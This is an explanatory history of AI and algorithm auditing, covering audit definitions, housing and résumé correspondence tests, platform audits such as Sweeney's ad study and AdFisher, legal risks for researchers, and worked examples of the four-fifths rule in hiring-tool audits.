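# How AI auditing developed, from algorithm audits to audits of frontier models

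## What counts as an audit of an AI system

AI auditing means examining an AI system, or the organisation that builds or runs it, to establish whether claims about the system are accurate or whether it meets a standard. The standard may be a law against discrimination, a technical norm or a company's own published promise. The practice descends in part from tests for racial discrimination in housing that the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored in the 1970s. In 2014 researchers proposed testing internet platforms in a similar way. Since then journalists, academics, consultants and companies' own staff have audited software that ranks job applicants, scores defendants or recognises faces. By 2026 proposals for audits extended to the companies that train the most capable AI models.

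All these people use "audit" to mean different things. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) observed in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that the word had come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. This loose usage suits some companies, because a firm can advertise that its product passed an audit when the product only received a friendly review on terms the firm chose. Critics call this audit-washing, a term used in the title of *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, a think-tank paper from the German Marshall Fund.

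### Two traditions that share the word

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment that tests for discrimination. Researchers send real employers résumés of equal quality, some under the name Emily and others under Lakisha, and count the replies. The employers do not know that they are research subjects and have not agreed to be. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) acknowledged that the method wastes innocent people's time and typically aims to show that its subjects behave immorally or even break the law. They argued that scholars tolerate it only because the evidence matters so much. Their proposal to audit platforms changed the target of audits. The housing tests of the 1970s estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine or a video site usually concerns one named company.

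In a financial audit, a client commissions the auditor, gives them access to its books and pays the fee. The auditor then states whether the accounts follow accounting standards. English law first required such audits in the mid-nineteenth century, to protect shareholders from company directors. According to the German Marshall Fund, auditors then had no uniform standards or organised profession. In the United States, independent audits became established only after the crash of 1929, when Congress required public companies to produce audited statements.

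Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, applied the model of financial auditing to AI. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a law or another set of norms. All six researchers list an affiliation with BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they know the work first-hand and have a stake in what counts as an audit.

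The traditions lead to very different audits of a résumé screener, a program that scores job applications and passes the highest scorers to a recruiter. A researcher in the Emily-and-Lakisha tradition would apply for jobs under invented names, tell nobody and compare the callbacks. This researcher could publish freely but would see only what any applicant sees. An auditor on the financial model would sign a contract with the vendor, receive its test records and report whether the product meets a given law or standard. That auditor would depend on the vendor for the fee, and perhaps for permission to publish.

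Lam and colleagues would not call studies done without the company's invitation audits, because in their view an audit requires formal access to the system. They also point out that journalists seldom call their own investigations audits. This definition is reasonable for designing a certification scheme, but it would leave too much out of a history. According to *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, studies by outsiders with no tie to the company have done a great deal to make the public aware of algorithmic harm. A workable compromise is to use the longer term "algorithm audit" for a study that tests how an automated system behaves, often without the operator's help.

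### Evaluation, verification, assessment, audit, assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest set of definitions. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, but its terms also apply to the résumé screener.

Evaluation means measuring or analysing some property of a system or of the organisation that runs it. An evaluator might run ten thousand old applications through the screener and count how many women it picks, without judging the result. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true. If the vendor says the screener never sees applicants' names, a verifier searches the code and logs for names. In this vocabulary, assessment covers both activities, whether rigorous or informal.

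An audit is narrower. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, and concludes from the evidence whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets the applicable standards. An audit of the screener would produce a signed opinion.

Other writers distinguish audits from assessments differently. Lam and colleagues distinguish them by outcome. A risk assessment of the screener might end in a ranked list of worries (applicants with foreign degrees, applicants who took years off to raise children), whereas an audit has to end in something like a pass or a fail, so that other people can act on it. The German Marshall Fund says an assessment compares a firm with its own goals, while an audit compares it with standards set by third parties, and it considers the assessment the weaker check. Google, for example, once submitted a privacy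 assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against it several times over its services in the same period.

The example is also a problem for Brundage and colleagues, who count checking a company's own claims as part of auditing. They acknowledge that if a company claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release, an auditor has almost nothing to verify, so they want auditors to apply outside standards too.

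An audit produces assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim. In British policy, the word also covers the services that supply that confidence. Financial auditors distinguish limited assurance from the stronger "reasonable" assurance, a term that technology law has adopted. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that Article 37 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires yearly outside audits that establish compliance with "a reasonable level of assurance". Brundage and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers. For the screener, the level of assurance depends largely on whether the auditor read the vendor's test report or repeated the tests. Even repeating the tests would not guarantee that the product is fair. The public tends to believe that audits guarantee more than auditors have agreed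 to check, a mismatch known as the expectations gap.

### Who audits, and what they can see

People in the field classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. The organisation's own staff carry out first-party audits, contractors and others with a business interest in the organisation carry out second-party audits, and independent outsiders carry out third-party audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* gives an example of each. Amazon's internal review of a hiring algorithm that the company abandoned was a first-party audit. The researchers Wilson and Mislove carried out a second-party audit when they worked as contractors to examine the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates. The news organisation ProPublica had no contract with anyone when it analysed a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, so its audit was third-party.

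More independent auditors tend to have less access. Insiders have the documents and the data, as *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) notes, but outsiders will doubt their independence. Third parties may have to rely on public information.

This scheme is harder to apply when the developer pays the auditor. Under the strict rule, which *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) also follows, any contract with the developer makes an audit second-party. Lam and colleagues, following financial auditing, would call an auditor independent even when the client pays, provided there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. Either rule can be defended, but readers rarely know which one a company is using. When pymetrics promoted its review as a "third-party audit", researchers protested in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

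Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, the auditor sends the system inputs, such as résumés, and reads its outputs, such as scores. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access lets the auditor examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its internal activity as it processes a résumé. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether hidden abilities surface. Outside-the-box access covers material surrounding the model, including source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Definitions vary somewhat. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, include training data in white-box access.

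*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system under audit, whatever its inner design, and because a tester can easily query an AI system repeatedly. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough. Nobody can try every possible input, so the findings depend on which inputs the auditor thought of. A hiring screener could satisfy a simple statistical test for non-discrimination and still rest on biased reasoning, and a vendor who knew the test could adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw. The two positions are compatible. Black-box testing can show that the screener favours men, but finding out that it learned to do so from ten years of a company's past hires requires access to the training data.

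An auditor with good access still has to decide whether to run its own tests or check the client's. Lam and colleagues designed their procedure around checking the client's tests. This is more efficient for clients that have internal audit teams, and an auditor who has run the tests may be too involved to judge them impartially. They acknowledge that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping.

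### What standard they apply, and who learns the result

An auditor needs a criterion to reach a verdict from a measurement. Lam and colleagues define criteria as observable conditions precise enough for the auditor to say unambiguously whether the system satisfies each one. Criteria may come from a statute, an industry standard, a list of ethical principles or a company's safety policy. For hiring software, they have mostly come from discrimination law, which in the United States recognises two kinds of discrimination.

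Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of race, sex or another legally protected characteristic. A screener programmed to take points off for women's names would be a clear example.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent. A hiring screener that deducts points for employment gaps could have a disparate impact on women if more women than men have such gaps and the job does not require continuous employment.

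Each wrong needs its own test. Changing the name on a résumé from Emily to Edward would reveal a penalty on women's names but not one on career gaps. To find the career-gap penalty, an auditor has to compare how often the screener selects men and women across many applications, and someone then has to ask whether the job justifies the rule. An audit confined to differences in outcomes or errors between demographic groups is a bias audit, the kind that New York City requires for automated hiring tools. It does not measure how well the screener picks employees.

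The findings may go to the client, a regulator, a court or the public. Companies seldom share the results of first-party audits with outsiders. HireVue, another seller of hiring software, commissioned an outside audit but let people read the report only if they signed a non-disclosure agreement. Lam and colleagues report that most auditing efforts publish neither outcomes nor procedures, often because of confidentiality agreements with clients, and they would make some public disclosure part of the definition of an audit. Without it, they argue, the public's distrust shifts from the company to the auditor, who then also needs to be audited. Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy, because some details of a frontier system would help attackers. They would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and let everyone else read a summary or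 a redacted version.

### The organisation, the model and the application

Suppose that the screener's vendor built it on a language model rented from a large AI developer. An auditor now has three things to examine. A governance audit looks at an organisation: who approves a release, who handles complaints, whether anyone can stop a launch. A model audit looks at the underlying model apart from any particular use. An application audit looks at the finished product in its setting, with the employer's cut-off score and the recruiter who reads the shortlist. (Jakob Mökander and colleagues have joined the three in one layered scheme for language models.)

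A dispute over Amazon's face recognition software shows why the distinction matters. The American Civil Liberties Union, an advocacy group, reported that the software had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon objected that the group had used a confidence threshold of 80%, while the company recommended 99% for public safety work, and the group replied that 80% was the default setting. The dispute was about the application, so inspecting the model alone could not have settled it. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that audits should study systems as people use them. For example, a recruiter can reintroduce bias into a list of candidates that hiring software compiled fairly.

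Brundage and colleagues, who focus on developers, call it an "abstraction error" to test one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation, because harm can also come from weak security or from a model that the company uses only internally. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has audited the underlying frontier model. By that standard, the screener's vendor cannot get a fully credible audit on its own.

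The forms of audit below appear in order of date, each placed at its proposal, its law or an early example.

| Date | Form | Who examines what |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | Paired testing | Researchers and community groups test landlords and sellers of homes |
| 2004 | Résumé correspondence study | Economists send invented applications to employers |
| 2011 | Validation of bank models | Banks review their own models, including credit models, under Federal Reserve guidance |
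| 2014 | Algorithm audit | Researchers test online platforms from outside |
| 2016 | Journalistic audit | Reporters analyse a named system |
| 2018–2020 | Civil rights audit | Civil rights specialists review the technology company that commissioned them |
| 2019 | Algorithmic impact assessment, in a US bill | Companies assess their own automated systems |
| 2021 | Ethics-based audit | Auditors compare systems and conduct with stated principles |
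| 2021, in effect 2023 | Mandatory bias audit | Independent auditors examine hiring tools used in New York City |
| By 2022 | Assurance services, in a British government roadmap | Firms sell audits and related checks |
| 2022 | Platform audit | Independent organisations review very large online platforms under EU law |
| 2023 | Frontier model evaluation | Outside testers probe a model before its release |
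| 2024 | Third-party checks under the EU AI Act | Outside bodies assess certain high-risk systems |
| 2026 | Frontier audit, as a proposal | Independent auditors examine frontier developers with access to non-public information |

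## Paired testing and the first algorithm audits

Paired testing is the oldest method in this history. An organisation that suspects landlords of discrimination sends two testers, one white and one Black, to ask about the same flat. It tries to match them on everything else a landlord might care about, so they report the same income, kind of job, family and moving date. They contact the agent separately, a short time apart. Each tester then writes down, without talking to the other, whether the agent had a flat to show, the rent quoted and any other addresses suggested. A coordinator compares the two accounts and notes which tester fared better.

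A single pair proves little, since another tenant may have taken the flat between the two visits. To study a whole city, the organisers repeat the test with many landlords and count how often each tester does better. Suppose that in 100 pairs the white tester does better 20 times and the Black tester 8 times. Accidents should favour each tester equally often, so if they were the only cause, the 28 unequal pairs would split roughly evenly. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 8 would occur by chance less than 4% of the time.

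American civil rights groups also used paired tests to enforce the law against particular landlords. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibited refusing to sell or rent housing on grounds such as race or religion, as McRae explains in *Havens Realty Corp. v Coleman*. But US courts hear a case only from someone who has personally suffered an injury. This requirement, known as standing, posed a problem for testers because they never intended to rent the flat.

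In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court considered whether testers could sue under the Fair Housing Act. According to Quimbee's study aid of the same name, a fair-housing group had sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask about apartments near Richmond, Virginia. The company told Coleman that it had no vacancies and told Willis that it did. The Court held that testers have standing under the Act when they receive false information about the availability of housing, as Barth (1982) summarizes in *Civil Rights*. A tester who was lied to could therefore both gather the evidence and bring the case. The Act forbids lying to "any person" about availability because of race, so the lie itself injured Coleman, whether or not she meant to move. Willis could not sue on that ground because the company had told him the truth.

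In-person testing can't fully isolate the effect of race. Sandvig and colleagues point out that any two people differ in more than race, so an agent may simply have liked one tester better. Testers also know what the study is about, and those who expect discrimination may subtly provoke it.

### Invented applicants

Written applications can be matched much more closely. In a correspondence study, the researcher decides at random which name goes on which application. In one such study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Half had names common among white Americans, and half had names common among African Americans. Each invented applicant's phone number led to a voicemail greeting recorded by someone of the appropriate race and gender.

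White names received 50% more callbacks. Black Intervention's *Five Most Surprising Finds*, a later commentary on the study, gives the rates as 9.65% and 6.45%. To see whether luck could produce such a gap, assume that names make no difference and pool the two groups. The overall callback rate is then 8.05%, and each group has 2,435 résumés. The test statistic is the observed gap divided by the typical size of a chance gap:

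z = (0.0965 − 0.0645) / √(0.0805 × 0.9195 × (1/2,435 + 1/2,435)) ≈ 4.1

A value of 4.1 or more in either direction would occur by chance in fewer than one in 20,000 such studies. The calculation treats every résumé as independent, which is only roughly true because the researchers sent several to each employer.

The gap was much the same across occupations, industries and sizes of employer. A stronger résumé also helped applicants with white-sounding names more than it helped applicants with Black-sounding names. The reason for the gap is harder to establish, because a correspondence study measures how employers treat applicants, and several motives can produce the same treatment. According to *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the employers may have been prejudiced or may have taken race as a sign of lower productivity. They might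 also have read social class into the names, though Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence of that.

### From landlords to platforms

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed testing online platforms this way, and their first example was American Airlines. The airline owned SABRE, a computer system that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. Its staff noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the list and adjusted the ranking so that American's own flights came first, even when they were longer and more expensive. The airline's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984, regulators required operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

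Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure would be enough for a modern platform. They set out five designs for an audit.

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | The platform's source code | An account of the rules in the code | Code reveals little without the data it runs on |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ordinary activity that users describe or agree to share | A record of what different people saw | No random assignment, so causes stay unclear |
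| Scraping audit | Automated requests from a researcher's script | The pages or listings that the platform returns | No randomised groups, and a risk of breaking the law |
| Sock puppet audit | Fake users, run by software and alike except for one trait | Differences in what the platform shows each group | Deception, false data and the same legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Set tasks that paid or volunteer testers carry out | Differences between testers, places or accounts | The cost of recruiting enough people |

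A code audit can miss discrimination because no engineer writes a line that tells the program to discriminate if the user is not white. Code can also be hard to interpret. The discussion site Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what part of it did. They made progress by feeding data into the code and watching the results, which is close to what an outside tester does. Publishing code also helps spammers, so Reddit kept one piece secret.

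User surveys depend on memory, and people may be reluctant to discuss their health or income. Scraping avoids both problems. A journalist at *The Atlantic* found 76,897 film categories on Netflix by requesting one web address after another, but this didn't show how the site treated different people.

The sock puppet audit most closely resembles the paired test, with software in place of the actors. But Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced audit was the most promising, largely for legal reasons, because someone a researcher pays to use a website is still a genuine user. An early example was $heriff, a browser extension described in *Crowd-assisted Search for Price Discrimination in E-Commerce* (2013). Shoppers used it to flag products whose prices looked suspicious, and it helped the researchers extract the prices. In a three-month trial, the researchers found price differences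 between locations on both well-known and obscure shopping sites.

### Adverts for arrest records

The best-known early audit, *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (Sweeney, 2013), started with a search for its author's name, Latanya Sweeney. The search brought up an advert implying that someone with that name had an arrest record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records, but its own database held no arrest record for the name. Searches for "Kristen Sparrow" brought up no such advert, although the database did list an arrest under that name.

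To check for a pattern, Sweeney took 63 first names that earlier research had linked to Black or white Americans, many of them from Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Where she could find photographs, 88% of the people with Black-identifying names appeared Black and 96% of those with white-identifying names appeared white. In the autumn of 2012 she searched for every full name on Google and on the website of Reuters, which carried adverts supplied by Google. She cleared the browser's history and cookies before each search.

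On the Reuters site, the word "arrest" appeared in 291 of the 488 Instant Checkmate adverts for Black-identifying names (60%) and in 308 of the 638 for white-identifying names (48%). On Google itself, 92% of the company's adverts for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names, but the second figure is based on only 66 adverts. The paper gives the total number of "arrest" adverts on Reuters as 544, but 291 and 308 add up to 599. The significance test Sweeney reports fits the larger number, so the error is probably in the total and does not affect the finding.

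Sweeney could not tell who had caused the difference. Instant Checkmate supplied several versions of its advert, bid for names in Google's auction and said it had given Google the same texts for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. *Using Algorithm Audits to Understand AI* (2022), a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, offers two explanations that a researcher who sees only the finished page cannot tell apart: Google might have targeted Black-sounding names deliberately, or internet users might have clicked more often on the arrest version when the name sounded Black.

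### What personalisation and noise do to a matched pair

Sweeney's comparison was fairly simple because the name was part of the search. Comparing what a website shows to two different users is harder.

Personalisation complicates paired testing on websites, which adjust their pages to a visitor's location, device, browser and past purchases. If a woman on an iPhone in Boston and a man on a Windows laptop in Dallas see different prices, gender is only one of many possible explanations. To test for the effect of gender, the auditor has to match the visitors on everything else the site can detect.

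The other is noise, meaning differences that would appear even between identical visitors. A shop may sell out of a product between two searches, or two of its data centres may hold different prices. Many sites also run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and compare what people buy. An auditor who sends one man and one woman to a site may mistake any of these differences for discrimination.

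Hannak, Soeller and colleagues, in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014), accounted for noise by adding a duplicate visitor to each comparison. To compare Firefox users with Safari users, they would send two Firefox visitors and one Safari visitor at the same moment. Any difference between the two Firefox visitors' results has to be noise. If 2% of prices differ between the two Firefox visitors and 5% differ between Firefox and Safari, the excess points to personalisation. The method gives an overall rate but cannot show whether any single price was personalised.

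They looked for price discrimination, which means showing people different prices for the same item, and price steering, which means changing which items people see, or their order, so that more expensive ones come first. To measure steering, they adapted a score that search engineers use to judge rankings, replacing each item's relevance with its price. The score is the first price plus each later price divided by the base-2 logarithm of its position. Three items listed from most to least expensive at $300, $200 and $100 score 300 + 200/1 + 100/1.58, or about 563. The reverse order scores about 489. Dividing by the highest possible score gives 1 for the first order and 0.87 for the reverse.

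The team paid 300 people a dollar each to run searches on 16 shopping and travel sites in their own browsers. A server repeated every search in two browsers with no history, one for comparison and the other as a duplicate of that comparison. The researchers found evidence of personalisation on nine sites. Most sites showed inconsistent prices for under 0.5% of products, but individual gaps could be large. One participant saw a hotel priced at $633 that was listed at $565 in both browsers with no history.

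Real users differ in too many ways to show which feature changes a site's prices or search results, so Hannak and colleagues also created fake accounts and varied one feature at a time. Cheaptickets and Orbitz gave logged-in members lower hotel prices. Home Depot showed mobile users different results from desktop users. On Expedia and Hotels.com, even the twins had rarely matched in the experiment with real users, which made the comparison useless. Using the fake accounts, the researchers found that both sites were running A/B tests that steered some visitors towards more expensive hotels, which helped to explain the mismatches. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *E-commerce sites personalize search results to maximize profits* (2014) that the sites might be checking whether people who saw expensive hotels first tended to book them.

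Advertising is noisier still, because the pool of adverts changes by the hour and the simulated users compete for the same ones. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, built AdFisher, a tool for these conditions. In one experiment it created 1,000 simulated users with fresh browsers and set half to female and half to male on Google's settings page. All then visited 100 employment websites and collected adverts from the *Times of India*.

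The researchers could run only ten browsers at once, so they worked in 100 batches and compared users only within a batch. They used 900 of the simulated users to train a program to tell male users from female ones by the adverts they saw, rather than guessing in advance which adverts would differ. They then tested the program on the remaining 100 users, and it was right 93% of the time. To see whether luck could explain this, they shuffled the gender labels at random within each batch a million times and found that the program almost never scored as well on the shuffled labels.

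The adverts that distinguished the male group from the female group came from a career coaching service and promised jobs paying over $200,000. Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. This result became famous, but it comes from one of the team's five experiments on gender, run in May 2014. The other four found no significant difference. When the team repeated the experiment in July, the coaching adverts appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170. All 48 went to the male group, but that was too few for a firm conclusion.

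Another AdFisher result held up better. Simulated users who visited websites about substance abuse saw 3,309 adverts for a rehabilitation centre, while the control group saw none. Google's settings page, which was supposed to show users the interests it had inferred, listed nothing. Three further experiments gave the same result. For both findings, Datta and colleagues declined to say whether Google or the advertisers were responsible, because they could not see inside the system.

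The vanishing job adverts illustrate why one test is not enough. Metaxa, Park and colleagues (2021) reviewed two decades of algorithm audits, in fields from health to politics, and drew up nine considerations for auditors. As Stanford HAI summarises them, these include legal risk and the need to audit continuously, because a single audit captures one moment.

### Testing without permission

The legal risk in the United States came mainly from the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law that makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation. Website owners could argue that their terms of service defined what was authorised, and those terms commonly ban fake accounts and automated downloads. One member of Sandvig's team received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. The team complained that the law gave more weight to a company's processor time than to the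 hours housing testers had taken from honest landlords. They wanted an exception for audits in the public interest, and for scholarly associations to stop treating a company's terms as binding on researchers.

Sandvig, Wilson and other researchers then challenged the law in court because they wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake accounts and feared prosecution. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington concluded that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act, and dismissed the case as moot. A year later, the Supreme Court narrowed the law nationwide in *Van Buren v. United States*. The case concerned a police officer who had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that a person who is allowed to obtain information does not violate the Act by misusing it. It did not decide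 whether a written policy, as opposed to a technical barrier such as a password, can make access unauthorised.

These rulings made it much less likely that a researcher would be prosecuted for opening a fake account. A company can still sue for breach of contract or close the account. Losing an account is a serious threat to anyone testing a commercial AI model, because the test usually runs through an account with the developer, and an attempt to provoke harmful answers can look like abuse. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a safe harbour. AI companies would promise not to sue researchers who test their models in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find, and would protect those researchers from losing their accounts.

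### Swapping names in a language model

A language model is in some ways an ideal subject for a correspondence study. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so Bertrand and Mullainathan had to vary the résumés and rely on averages. A model in a new session has no record of the previous one, so the auditor can submit an identical résumé as Emily and then as Lakisha, ask each time whether to offer an interview, and repeat the question often enough to average out the randomness in the model's answers, all without wasting an employer's time. However, the auditor also writes the model's instructions, which may be quite different from a recruiter's.

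In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested for hiring bias in commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in several models that anyone can download. Earlier tests had suggested that a simple instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove bias. When Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups despite such instructions. Where the models showed a bias, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. An auditor who expected the pattern of the 2004 experiment and counted only the cases in which the white name did better would have missed the racial bias.

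## The four-fifths rule in audits of hiring algorithms

An auditor testing a hiring tool for disparate impact has to decide how large a gap between groups' selection rates matters. Auditors of hiring software have often used the four-fifths rule, which US agencies published in 1978, long before employers used software to rank applicants.

The law behind the rule goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to have a high school education or to pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Supreme Court held that such requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law against job discrimination, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

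Congress wrote the disparate-impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion hostile to the doctrine, summarises the three steps a lawsuit now has. The plaintiff first shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

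The four-fifths rule is relevant only to the plaintiff's first step in a disparate impact case. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, adopted in 1978 by four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the text in force at the EEOC (2024), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact, or disparate impact, if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must then validate it, for example by showing that people who score well on a test also do well at work.

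The word "generally" allows exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

### Three worked cases

The adverse impact ratio is one selection rate divided by another:

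ratio = (share of the group selected) / (share selected in the group with the highest rate)

The table below also gives z, the test statistic from the Emily-and-Lakisha calculation. By convention, statisticians call a gap significant when z is above about 2, because chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5% of the time.

| Group with the highest rate | Comparison group | Ratio | z | Below four-fifths? | Significant? |
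|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 200 (50%) | 36 of 100 (36%) | 0.72 | 2.3 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| 9,000 of 10,000 (90%) | 8,500 of 10,000 (85%) | 0.94 | 10.7 | No | Yes |

With 300 applicants, the two measures agree. The ratio is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. The overall selection rate is 136/300, or 45.3%, so

z = (0.50 − 0.36) / √(0.453 × 0.547 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 2.3

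An auditor would report adverse impact, and the employer would have to justify the tool.

The groups of ten have the lowest ratio in the table but the weakest evidence of adverse impact. Assigning the eight jobs at random among these 20 applicants would produce a gap of at least two jobs between the groups about 65% of the time. One more selection from the group with the lower selection rate would have raised the ratio to exactly 0.80, which satisfies the rule. For cases like this, the Guidelines allow the agencies to consider results over a longer period, or results from the same procedure elsewhere.

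With 20,000 applicants, the tool easily passes the four-fifths rule, even though chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between its selection rates of 85% and 90%. The gap looks larger if the auditor counts rejections, because the tool rejects 15% of one group and 10% of the other, making members of the first group 50% more likely to be rejected. When the highest selection rate is 90%, the rule flags another group's rate only if it is below 72%. Hiring software is most useful to employers that make a large number of selections, and *Select Issues* (2023), the EEOC's guidance on hiring algorithms, warned that small differences may indicate adverse impact in such cases.

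Significance tests have the opposite weakness. If a tool selected 50% of 100,000 men and 49.5% of 100,000 women, z would be 2.2 and the ratio of selection rates would be 0.99. The difference would probably be real, but few people would think it serious. An auditor therefore needs the ratio, the z-score and the number of applicants.

### From rule of thumb to pass mark

A software vendor can check the ratio while developing its product. The vendor trains a model to predict who will do well in a job, runs it on people whose race and sex are known, and calculates the ratio for each group. If any ratio is below 0.80, the vendor can remove the inputs that contribute most to the gap and retrain the model, repeating this until every ratio is at least 0.80.

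*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), by Manish Raghavan and colleagues, examined vendors' claims about bias and found vendors using the rule as a constraint in this way. The practice makes sense as a defence against lawsuits, because a plaintiff has trouble making an initial case against a tool with no disparate impact, and the Guidelines do not require the employer to validate such a tool. Raghavan and colleagues remarked that it might still seem overly cautious, since the law forbids only a disparate impact that is unjustified or avoidable.

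The last step of a disparate-impact lawsuit gives vendors another reason to reduce adverse impact, because a plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that met its needs. Training a model can produce many versions that predict about equally well, and some will have less adverse impact. The EEOC warned in 2023 that an employer might be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version that came up during development.

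Many computer scientists now treat the rule as if it were the law. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), for example, calls it the "dominant legal test" for adverse impact in the United States and counts any ratio below 0.80 as a failure.

Wilson, Mislove and colleagues audited the hiring software of pymetrics and reported the results in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). Applicants play the company's computer games, and a model compares their play with that of people who already do the job well. The auditors were paid contractors with access to the source code. They checked whether the software did what pymetrics claimed, and in particular whether the company's tests would stop a model that violated the four-fifths rule from reaching a client. They concluded that the tests worked as the company had described.

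Critics disputed the auditors' independence and also criticized the audit's scope. The audit did not establish whether success at the games predicts success at work. Its scope was defensible for an audit of one specific claim, but "passed an independent audit" sounds like a much broader endorsement.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) later measured adverse impact in pymetrics's recommendations themselves, across many positions and employers, and argued that auditors should analyse each position separately. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for a sales job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for a clerical job. If an auditor pools the two jobs, the tool recommends 80 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women, a ratio of 1. Analysed separately, each job has a ratio of 0.60, which disadvantages women in sales and men in clerical work.

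Analyzing each position separately makes false alarms more likely. If an auditor tested 1,000 positions in which nothing was wrong, about 50 would look significant at the 5% level by chance, so the auditor has to correct for the number of tests. The researchers also looked for "systemic rejection", in which an applicant is rejected everywhere they apply. This is a particular worry when many employers use the same vendor, because an algorithm that misjudges an applicant for one employer may do so for the others too. Comparing the selection rates of groups would not reveal such rejections.

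### The case against a single number

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), by Elizabeth Anne Watkins and colleagues, argues that computer scientists turned one piece of discrimination law into a "disparate impact" metric and built it into software for measuring fairness, without the legal context that gave the rule its meaning.

An auditor can't tell from the selection-rate ratio alone whether a hiring test is lawful. A fire department's agility test with a ratio of 0.70 for women fails the four-fifths rule, but it may still be lawful if firefighters need that agility and no equally good test excludes fewer women. A personality quiz may be unlawful even though its ratio of 0.85 passes the rule, if the gap is statistically significant and the quiz has nothing to do with the job.

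The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. An employer who hired by tossing a coin would have a ratio close to 1 in any large group of applicants. In a more realistic example, 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 people in each group are qualified. A tool picks 40 men, all of them qualified, and 40 women, only 20 of them qualified. The ratio is 1, but a qualified man has an 80% chance of selection and a qualified woman a 40% chance. Computer scientists call this gap of 40 percentage points the equal opportunity difference. Measuring it requires knowing who is qualified, and employers seldom find out how the people they rejected would have performed.

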